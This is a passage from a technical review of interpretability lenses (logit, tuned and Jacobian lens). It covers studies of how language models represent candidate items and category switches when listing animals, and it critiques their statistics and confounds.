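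Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how serious the problem is. They averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages from the logit lens with those from the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. At a comma in a list of animals, such a readout would show a comma.

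Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned linear map and shift to $h_L$ before the unembedding. Each layer has its own map and shift, trained to match the model's final probabilities. The two lenses can give opposite results for an early layer. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up over 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers, probably because there are so many of them.

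### Where staying and leaving separate

In the readouts from Llama-3.3-70B, the probabilities at switches and at other steps began to differ around layer 39, about halfway through the model's 80 layers. The table gives the average probability per token over the layers after that.

| Next step in the human list | Within-category set | Between-category set |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.0035 | 0.0005 |
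| Switch | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

When the person was about to stay in the category, the model gave a typical member of that category seven times the probability of a typical word outside it. Before a switch, the two probabilities were almost equal. Nearly all of this change came from the category's own members, whose average probability was less than a quarter as high before switches. The average for words outside the category was only slightly higher.

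The drop from 0.0035 to 0.0008 looks much larger than the differences in the final output. One possible reason is that a few very confident predictions can dominate an average of probabilities. If a within-category set has 30 tokens and one of them has a probability of 0.9, the average for that step is at least 0.03, far above 0.0035. A minority of steps with an obvious next animal could therefore produce most of the difference in the table. Medians, or averages of log probabilities, would show whether the typical step changes as much.

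The starting point at layer 39 is also uncertain, since the logit lens could have missed an earlier difference. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The logit lens first showed the relevant computation at layers 9 to 11, but a tuned lens showed it six layers earlier. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that some directions in a model's activations can steer it towards a task even where the logit lens cannot decode the answer. Layer 39 is therefore best read as the latest point at which the difference could have arisen.

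Some researchers use the method only on layers where they trust it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used only the last ten layers and treated the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes. Averaging over all layers after 39 is less cautious. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would be a simple check.

### Reading a list and producing one

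In all of these analyses, the model was reading lists that people had written. Given the same prompt and the same words, its activations at a comma are identical whether it generated the words or a researcher pasted them in. But people switch more often than these models do, so human lists contain sequences that the model would seldom write, and the person decides where each switch occurs. Lacosse and colleagues therefore measured how well a model anticipates people's switches, which is different from how it searches when it writes its own list.

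Leckie and colleagues studied the second question using lists that five smaller models had produced themselves. In every model, animals that began a new cluster had significantly lower probabilities than those that continued one. The researchers see this as a sign of an exploratory search for the next animal. They found a similar difference in earlier layers with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which corrects for changes in representation between layers.

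In one respect, though, human lists provide the better test. When a model writes a list, the program draws each animal from the same probabilities that the researcher is studying, so switches tend to fall where the within-category total is low. Suppose this total is 0.9 at 100 commas and 0.3 at another 100. About 10 switches will follow the first group and 70 the second. The average total is then 0.375 before a switch and 0.75 before any other step, whatever the reason for the difference between the two groups. The within-category total will therefore almost always be lower before a model's own switches.

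A model's token probabilities need not reflect when a person switches clusters. The drop that Lacosse and colleagues found is modest evidence that they do, but it does not show that the model tracks how much of the cluster is left. People may switch more often after unusual animals such as platypus, which have few close relatives, and a model might give no animal a high probability after platypus even at the start of a cluster. Comparing switches with other steps that follow the same animal would help separate the two explanations.

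### Low probability by counting

The finding that animals at switches have a lower probability has an even simpler explanation. Suppose that four pets remain unnamed and share a probability of 0.6, while 200 other animals share the remaining 0.4. If each set divides its share equally, the numbers at this comma are:

| | Remaining pets | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals | 4 | 200 |
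| Total probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of each animal | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Surprisal of each animal | 2.7 bits | 9.0 bits |

If the program continues the list many times from this comma, every animal at a switch will have a probability of 0.002, and every animal that continues the cluster will have a probability of 0.15. Surprisal would separate switches from non-switches perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even though only the random draw differs between them.

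The same thing happens when a switch is more likely than not. If the pets share only 0.2, each still has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for each outsider. In general, if $n$ remaining members share a probability $w$ and $m$ outsiders share the rest, the average outsider is less probable than the average member whenever

$$\frac{1-w}{m} < \frac{w}{n}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \frac{n}{n+m}$$

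With 4 members and 200 outsiders, this holds unless the members' share falls below about 2 percent.

Real probabilities are less even. Elephant may be more likely than an obscure pet, and the draw favours the more likely animals outside the cluster, so the gap will be smaller and the AUC lower. But there are nearly always far more animals outside a cluster than left inside it. This difference in numbers could largely explain both the lower probabilities in Leckie and colleagues' lists and the AUC of 0.751 in Lacosse and colleagues' analysis.

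A low probability for the chosen animal also doesn't mean that the model was unusually uncertain. Uncertainty is a property of the whole distribution and is usually measured by entropy, the average surprisal of the possible outcomes. In the example, the entropy is 5.2 bits whether the model then draws a pet or an eagle. Leckie and colleagues describe their result as higher uncertainty about the next item at switches, but to show that, they would need to compare entropy at the commas before switches with entropy elsewhere.

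### What would point to an exploratory state

Higher entropy before switches would still not be enough, because a model could become more uncertain by running out of obvious animals. A better test would compare the model's probability of leaving a cluster with the probability expected from the suppression of repeats alone. Suppose that at the start of a cluster six pets have a probability of 0.125 each and all other animals share 0.25. After the model has named four of the pets, the remaining two share 0.25, so if nothing else has changed, the probability of leaving has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. A measured value of 0.8 would mean that the remaining pets had also become less likely relative to the other animals.

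The interpretation would then depend on which animals outside the pet category had become more likely. If only sea animals had, the cause might just be a strong association between the last pet and a fish. A general shift towards exploration should raise the probability of animals from many categories at once, as the global cue does in the foraging model of Hills and colleagues.

Researchers can also control for low probability directly by comparing switches to equally unlikely steps within a cluster, such as from cat to chinchilla. If the activations at the comma still differ, low probability alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison should also match the total probability of leaving the cluster, which would otherwise differ between the two groups.

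The most persuasive evidence of an exploratory state would be an internal signal that appears before the model samples the next token, predicts switches out of categories that the researchers did not use to find it, and changes the switch rate when they alter it. Leckie and colleagues looked for such a signal in the residual stream, using probes and steering, and those results are better evidence than the low probability of the animals named at switches.

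## Reading concepts from intermediate layers with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens works only at layers where the model already represents words much as it does at the end, so it can miss a signal that forms earlier. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for this. The J-lens estimates what the remaining layers usually do with an activation, then turns the result into words. The researchers tested it mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several of their experiments resemble parts of a fluency task.

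### From a small change to a list of words

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Suppose an experimenter slightly raises one of the numbers in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian records how much each number at the end moves for each number the experimenter could change. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

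$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\big[J_{t\to t'}\big], \qquad J_{t\to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The average runs over all starting positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and then rescales and unembeds the result, as in the logit lens:

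$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

A miniature example shows what the matrix adds. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix takes the first as the score for "shark" and the second as the score for "cat". At a middle layer, however, the model keeps the two numbers the other way round, and later layers swap them. The state (0, 3) then stands for "shark", but the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 3. The Jacobian captures the swap:

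$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens therefore gives the 3 to "shark". Real layers do more than rearrange numbers, and doubling a change to their input doesn't generally double the change in their output. The lens derives its map from small changes but applies it to the whole activation, so its readout is always an approximation.

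Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt. For example, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "eight" when the text asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and might make "scream" more likely in a story about a nervous child. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects should largely cancel out, leaving mainly the tendency to say "spider" or something close to it, now or later.

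Each token $i$ has a J-lens vector, $v_i = J_\ell^\top u_i$, where $u_i$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final rescaling. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why this vector is also useful for steering. In a single context $c$, a small push $\delta$ changes the token's score by $u_i^\top J_c\,\delta$. The average change over contexts is $v_i^\top\delta$. For a push of fixed size, this average is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_i$, though another direction may work better in any particular context.

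### Comparison with the other lenses

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output. An early activation often permits a good guess at that output, and a lens that makes the guess will skip the steps in between. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts required the model to get to "red" by way of "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers went on. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, while the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. (These layer numbers run from 0 to 100 and give the depth in percent.)

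Gurnee and colleagues then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions, where the model has to find one fact to look up another. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token at most layers. The tuned lens is therefore better for measuring how early one can predict the model's final preference for staying in a cluster, while the J-lens is better suited to finding a concept that the model uses on the way.

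The J-lens can reveal a concept many layers earlier than the logit lens. *MicroLens* (2026) applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city name, the state typically entered the J-lens's top five words at layer 7 and the logit lens's at layer 22. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activations at that position changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the represented state influenced the answer.

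### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has numbers, so there are countless ways to build the same activation out of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues allow only sums of a few vectors with positive weights:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The J-space is the set of all sums of this form. The sum closest to an activation is the activation's J-space component, and the difference between the two is the remainder. To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers increased the number of vectors in the sum until one more improved the fit less than a random direction would. The estimate was close to zero in the first third of the network, and its median was about 25 in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth.

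Those 25 vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation between activations therefore lies elsewhere, for instance in features that track grammar and formatting. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, warns against reading the figure as a tenth of the model's dimensions or of its information.

Several vectors can belong to one concept, as with "limit", "limits" and "Limit", so the number 25 isn't a count of ideas either. In their part of an invited *External commentary* on the work, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare the 25 with the three or four items that people are usually thought to hold in working memory, and suggest that this redundancy inflates the model's figure. An experiment with word lists gives a better estimate of the number of separate items.

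### Reading a list of related words

In this experiment the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any of the middle layers. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readout consisted mostly of animals, whether or not they had appeared in the list yet.

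When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 of its members were present within the first few items, including those the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through the J-lens vectors of its members, rather than recalling 80 separate words.

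These counts pool many layers. At any single layer, at most 25 of the 80 words can appear in the top 25. For unrelated words, the count fell from six to one or two at a single layer. A study that reads only one layer while the model produces a fluency list will therefore probably find far fewer candidates than the headline result suggests.

The researchers also changed the category partway through a list. After eight animals, a single colour word filled the readout with colours and removed most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Individual words remained in the readout long after the model had read them, until a new category cleared them.

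This looks a lot like a patch in semantic foraging, where one animal brings up its neighbours and a move to a new group replaces them. But next-word prediction could also explain why the lens shows members the model has not read. The word after a comma in a list of animals is almost certainly another animal, so a lens built to show upcoming words should show many animals.

That explanation is incomplete, because words also stayed in the readout after the model had read them, when a repeat was unlikely. Another experiment, which separates the two explanations more clearly, had the model copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", where the next token could only be the rest of the word, "orange" was still at the top of the readout across a range of layers. The J-lens can evidently show category members that the model isn't about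 to name.

But depletion is hard to measure when animals stay in the readout after the list has named them, because the number present is then a poor measure of how much of the patch is left. A researcher would need to separate named animals from unnamed ones and track their ranks individually. The block lists also show only how the readout responds to a switch that someone else has made. The colours took over after the first colour word had appeared, but a signal that leads to a switch would have to be present at the comma before that word.

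### Changing which item the model names

The next experiment is close to producing the first item of a fluency list. The model had to think of a member of a category, such as a sport or an animal, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". To test whether this representation affected the answer, the researchers exchanged it for "Rugby". With $v_s$ as the J-lens vector of the original word and $v_t$ as that of the target, the swap is

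$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \quad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ holds two numbers, the amounts of the two vectors in the activation. The function $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model output "Rugby".

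Across fourteen categories, the swap put the target among the model's five most likely answers on 88 percent of trials, although none of the targets had been in the top ten before. Some of this success follows from the definition of J-lens vectors, which are directions that make particular words more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained a second vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of this vector, made of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. They swapped that component and the remainder separately, at equal strength.

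A similar comparison used 90 two-hop prompts. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal was named in the question or the answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming: target in top five | Two-hop: target's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately derived vector | 59% | 61% |
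| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59 and 5 percent is not very surprising, because removing the directions that most affect what the model says should leave directions that have little effect on it. The two-hop results are stronger evidence, because the swapped concept is only a step toward the answer. Most of the remainder's 28 percent also seems to come from the concept being restored to the J-space at a later layer, since the effect nearly vanishes when the researchers prevent this.

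In a test of whether the same swap works for many questions (a country's capital, its language, its continent), the expected answer ranked first on 76 of 192 trials. Swaps between countries succeeded on 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between animals rarely worked and swaps between number words never did. The failures were concentrated among concepts that were already weak in the J-lens before the swap. So if a swap between two animals doesn't change a fluency list, the most likely reason may be that the lens captures those animals poorly, and the failure doesn't show that the model makes no use of them.

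Neel Nanda (2026), who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attempted a replication for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. On the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, naming swaps had a positive but weak effect. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The intermediate swap may therefore work simply because "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain this way. Nanda accepts the main findings and suspects that the two-hop questions were too easy. His tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the set-up contained errors. Studies of animal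 lists have mostly used even smaller open models, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports no success with GPT-2, one of the oldest of these.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model sentences that implied a country, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Avoiding a word therefore seems to depend on a representation in earlier layers than saying it does. A model writing a list also has to avoid particular words, but it may not need this earlier representation because those words are already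 in the text.

### Selecting an answer and producing one

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the ten most likely outputs at that position, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning without directly blocking its answers. They then tested the model on fourteen tasks, and this table sorts some of them by whether the prompt contains the answer.

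| Task | Answer in the prompt? | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Yes, as an option | Almost none |
| Picking the odd one out | Yes | Almost none |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Yes | Almost none |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | No | Large |
| Two-hop questions | No | Large; near zero at full strength |
| Summarising a text | The facts, but not the wording | Large |
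| Decoding a Caesar cipher | Only in coded form | Large |

Ablation lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not ablated. It also made Sonnet 4.5 worse at translation, analogies and sonnets, but not at judging sentiment or grammar.

Psychologists distinguish recognition, in which a person picks out the right item when it is shown, from free recall, in which the person has to come up with it. The tasks in the top half of the table resemble recognition, and the trivia questions resemble free recall. If the comparison holds, naming animals should also need the J-space, because the prompt offers no animals to choose from.

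The ablation also impairs decoding a cipher and summarising a text, neither of which is mainly a matter of recalling facts. The relevant distinction therefore seems to be between selecting an answer and producing one, which is broader than recognition versus recall. MMLU and TriviaQA also differ in content as well as format, since MMLU draws on school and university subjects and TriviaQA on general trivia. A fair test would ask the model the same trivia questions with and without four answer options, under the same ablation and with a correction for guessing.

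The trivia result also seems to conflict with another claim in the same work. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the "automatic" tasks that don't need the J-space, but trivia questions, which look like factual recall, were among the tasks where performance fell. One possible explanation is that many trivia questions take two steps, because the model must first identify a person or place from a description and then recall something about it.

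Nanda's account of factual recall suggests that the ablation could impair answers to even one-step questions, by deleting a fact after the model looks it up but before the model uses it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before it reaches the words that determine which fact is needed. Later positions then retrieve the right one. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", so the rule that spares likely outputs would not protect it there.

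The disagreement may also be partly about what "automatic" means. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if the model can still do it without the J-space. By that definition, answering trivia is not automatic. We can tell whether one-step recall is automatic only by sorting the questions by the number of steps they take.

The fourteen tasks did not include a fluency test, and it is hard to predict how ablation would affect one. To start a list, the model must produce an animal from the category alone. But continuing the list resembles ordinary text prediction, which ablation impaired much less than it impaired answers to two-hop questions. A fluency test could show whether ablation impairs switches to a new group more than steps within a cluster.

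Such a study should remove more than one vector. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) deleted the single concept that a question was about, and a Qwen model still gave its original answer 72 percent of the time. Two looped models, which pass activations repeatedly through the same layers, did so 71 and 61 percent of the time. Deleting an unrelated word never changed an answer, so the concept did affect the answers. But in one of the looped models, later passes rebuilt a deleted concept, and removing ten vectors at once had effects that removing one did not.

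### Names longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a name that spans several tokens. In place of "photosynthesis" it showed "phot", and "pangolin" would at best appear as a fragment that other words may share. On two-hop questions whose intermediate concepts ranged from one to four tokens, the lens did well with single-token concepts and much worse with longer ones. This would bias its readings for a list of animals, because rarer animals tend to have names with more tokens. A cluster could appear to run out of members when only its single-token members are gone.

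Gurnee and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word, and recorded the average activation $\mu_w$ at the point where it would come next. The word's vector is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the direction that best separates contexts calling for $w$ from the others. Its accuracy stayed about the same for names of one to four tokens. However, each word needs a few hundred passes through the model, and the readout sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. For a category with a few hundred members, the cost would be manageable.

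A concept may also have no name. In one experiment, the model had to repeat or change its last choice, depending on how it had turned out, and the J-lens showed "repeat" or "switch" to match. But the prompt had mentioned both strategies. An instruction to name animals does not mention switching, and a model could tend to leave a cluster without representing switching as a word.

### Early layers and the short horizon

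In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold no concepts of this kind or whether the lens fails to read them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason to suspect the lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a report on work still in progress. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer state, over the present and later positions, that follows from an activation $h$. The best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$ has the slope

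$$W^{*} = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If the activations follow a multivariate bell curve, this slope exactly equals the average Jacobian, by a theorem of the statistician Charles Stein. The J-lens is then the best linear readout of what the model will go on to represent. In practice the match is inexact because the later layers are not linear and real activations do not follow a bell curve. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

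The bell-curve condition is a serious limitation. If only about 25 of many thousands of J-lens vectors are active at a time, each vector's activation will be near zero on most texts and large on a few, which doesn't fit a bell curve. The theorem explains why the lens could work, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in the middle layers, where researchers mostly use it. The J-lens can also work in early layers, at least in Gemma-3-4B, where it could read the name of a state only a fifth of the way through the model.

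Yan and colleagues also asked which future positions the average actually reflects. For each pair of positions they measured the squared size of the Jacobian between them,

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \lVert J_{t\to t'} \rVert^2$$

A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these joined a position to itself or to one close by, and the others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones. Although the formula averages over all later text, the lens is therefore dominated by what the model will say almost immediately. The researchers rebuilt the lens from different subsets of pairs and tested it on six kinds of task:

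| Position pairs in the average | Places where the top ten include the intermediate concept | Final layers that already show the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| The strongest 20 percent | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Each position with itself | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

A "place" is one combination of layer and position, and both columns are averages. Keeping only the strongest pairs improved the lens on most tasks, though not on two-hop questions. A lens built only from each position's effect on itself found 91 percent as many concepts as the full lens. A lens without those effects found 80 percent as many, so a position's effects on itself and on other positions carry much of the same content. Nanda gives more weight to the distant positions, noting that in Claude, lenses restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

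In an animal list, the token after a comma begins the next animal, so the animals ranked highest by the J-lens at the comma are probably candidates for that next item. Because the lens has a short horizon, a plan to switch to birds three animals later could appear only faintly, even if the model relied on it.

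## Tracking candidate items and categories before a switch

With the J-lens, a researcher can track how candidate animals gain and lose strength inside a model as it writes its own list. Leckie and colleagues used it on small open models to measure how active an animal is before the model names it, how many unnamed members of the current category are among the strongest readouts, and how active labels such as "water" are before a switch into their category. They interpret all three as signs of foraging. The second measurement is closest to the theory because the unnamed members could be the resource that runs out in a patch.

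### Recording the readouts

Five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters each wrote 100 lists from the same one-line prompt. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every second layer, which gave 20 layers for Gemma-2-9B and 12 for Gemma-2-2B. They took their J-lenses from Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a web tool with ready-made lenses for 36 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. It had none for Llama-3.2-3B, so the J-lens results cover only the other four models.

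The researchers matched each animal to the first token of its name, which adds some noise. If a tokenizer splits "sea lion" after "sea", the animal gets the score for "sea", which could equally be a label for its category.

The researchers treated each list as one observation. They calculated the average difference between switches and other steps within each list, then tested whether these averages differed from zero. This prevents thousands of related steps from being counted as independent evidence. But all 100 lists come from the same model and prompt, so a tiny p-value shows only that the result is stable for that model and prompt.

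### An animal's activation before its name

An animal's activation rises over the steps before the model names it, but rises less if the animal begins a new cluster. Averaged over layers, activation just before the name was lower for animals that began a cluster than for those that continued one, by 0.39 standard deviations in Gemma-2-9B, 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B. Qwen2.5-7B also showed a significant gap. In Gemma-2-9B, the gap was present at every layer tested and reached 0.80 at layer 32. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was absent or reversed in the first few layers and appeared from layer 8 onward.

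Leckie and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the next item, which they regard as a mark of exploration, is present throughout the layers. A simpler explanation is that the readout merely reflects recent words. In the list "cow, pig, shark, whale, dolphin", the model has processed two sea animals by the comma before "dolphin", and either would raise the score of "dolphin" in such a readout. Before "shark", it has processed only farm animals. By definition, only an animal that continues a cluster follows a related one, so the gap in scores between animals that continue a cluster and those that begin one could arise without any exploratory state.

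This explanation works best for the last few steps. In Gemma-2-9B, a small gap was detectable up to eight steps before the name, even though its clusters averaged only 3.2 animals. Related animals could still be responsible, because some clusters are much longer than average and a model may return to a category it has already visited.

The size of the gap between the two kinds of step cannot show whether the model has begun to favour a particular destination. A better test would compare "shark" only with other animals outside the farm category, at the same comma. If "shark" already stood out from eagles and lizards in the middle layers, that would show that the model had begun to favour a destination.

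### Counting the supply

For the second measurement, Leckie and colleagues took the 25 tokens with the strongest J-lens activations at a given layer, which they call the J-space. They then counted the animals among these that belonged to the current category and had not yet appeared in the list. If $T_{25}$ is the set of 25 tokens, $C$ the current category and $N$ the set of animals already named, the supply is

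$$S = |\,T_{25} \cap (C \setminus N)\,|$$

where the bars mean "the number of members of". This invented example uses the ten strongest tokens instead of 25. The model is naming water animals, of which the category norms contain twelve.

| | After "shark, dolphin, whale," | After "octopus, seal," as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed water animals | octopus, seal, squid, crab | squid |
| Named water animals | shark, dolphin, whale | whale, octopus, seal |
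| Other animals | cat | cat, dog, rabbit, hamster |
| Words that are not animals | water, ocean | water, pet |
| Supply | 4 | 1 |
| Water animals left in the norms | 9 | 7 |

The supply falls by three although the model has named only two more animals, because "crab" has also dropped out of the top ten. The last row shows the simpler measure, $R = |C \setminus N|$, which counts the animals in the published category that the model has not yet named, without using its activations. The question is whether $S$ predicts switches better than $R$.

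Supply alone does predict switches. Its correlation with switching ranged from −0.31 to −0.50 across the four models and five bands of depth, and was significant in all but the first and last bands of Qwen. A correlation of −0.40 means supply accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in whether a step is a switch. Leckie and colleagues describe the effect as generally clearest in the middle layers. That fits Gemma-2-9B, but in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was strongest in the last fifth of the network.

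### Supply compared with the whole category

The next table shows the difference in how strongly switching correlated with supply and with the number of category members left in the norms. A negative number means supply was the better predictor, and an asterisk marks a significant advantage.

| Depth | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | −0.091* | −0.039 | +0.038 | +0.027 |
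| 20–40% | −0.137* | −0.028 | +0.026 | −0.067 |
| 40–60% | −0.140* | −0.027 | +0.010 | −0.076 |
| 60–80% | −0.059* | −0.049 | −0.012 | −0.064 |
| 80–100% | −0.016 | −0.080* | −0.062* | −0.038 |

Leckie and colleagues report that supply was the better predictor in every model except Qwen. This is correct for the band with the strongest effect in each model, but Gemma-2-9B is the only model in which supply has an advantage in more than one band. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage is limited to the last band, where the J-lens is close to the model's output. A count taken there mostly records how many members of the category are likely next tokens, so we should expect it to predict which token the program draws. The evidence that an internal pool of candidates matters earlier in the network therefore comes mainly from one model.

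The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect an advantage for supply but not a disadvantage. In the first band of Llama-3.1-8B, the simple count was the better predictor, and its lead would have been significant in a two-sided test. The simple count appears to have correlated with switching at about −0.42 in Llama and −0.28 in Gemma-2-9B, based on subtracting the differences in the table from the correlations for supply. One likely reason for the gap between the models is that Llama named 65 animals per list and Gemma 36. A longer list uses up more of each category, which leaves less for the J-lens to add.

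The result for Qwen is inconclusive rather than negative. Qwen's differences in the middle layers are almost as large as the significant difference in Gemma-2-2B. Judging by the reported p-values, only about half of Qwen's 100 lists entered the comparison, perhaps because a correlation can't be computed when every step in a list is a switch or when supply never varies.

The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller J-spaces, but only for the two Gemma models:

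| Tokens in the J-space | Gemma-2-9B: bands with an advantage | Gemma-2-2B: bands with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 15 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At 15 tokens, Gemma-2-2B's results look much more like Gemma-2-9B's, but at 5 tokens the simple count becomes the better predictor in all five bands. The finding is therefore fairly robust for Gemma-2-9B, but for Gemma-2-2B it depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers chose to use. Nobody has reported whether using 15 tokens would also help for Llama or Qwen.

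The definition of supply partly explains this pattern. With only five tokens, supply can never exceed five, so it can't distinguish a category with six animals left from one with sixteen. With a very large number of tokens, the J-space would contain the whole category, and supply would equal the simple count. Any advantage must therefore come from using an intermediate number of tokens, and the best number could differ between models. The researchers did not use more than 25 tokens because most of their categories have fewer than 25 animals.

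Supply could predict switches better than the simple count just because it excludes obscure animals. The norms include animals that a model may never name, and the J-lens leaves most of these out. A fairer comparison would count only the animals not yet named in the current list that appear in the same model's other 99 lists. If supply still predicted switches better than this count, the activations at that moment would be adding information about the current list, beyond the model's general habits.

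Differences between categories could also produce the correlation. Suppose the norms contain 30 birds and 6 rodents. Supply will usually be lower after the first rodent than after the first bird, and the model will probably leave the rodents sooner, although it has depleted neither group. To isolate depletion, a researcher could test within one category whether the model is more likely to leave the birds when fewer of them remain in the readout. The test should also hold cluster length constant, because supply falls as a cluster grows, and anything else that changes with each animal named could produce the same correlation.

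### Two definitions of the J-space

Leckie and colleagues attribute their top-25 definition to earlier work, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space by sparse decomposition, which searches for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum best reconstructs the activation. The two methods can select different words because the directions for different tokens can overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) also notes.

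Suppose three words have these vectors, and the activation is three parts "shark" and one part "pet":

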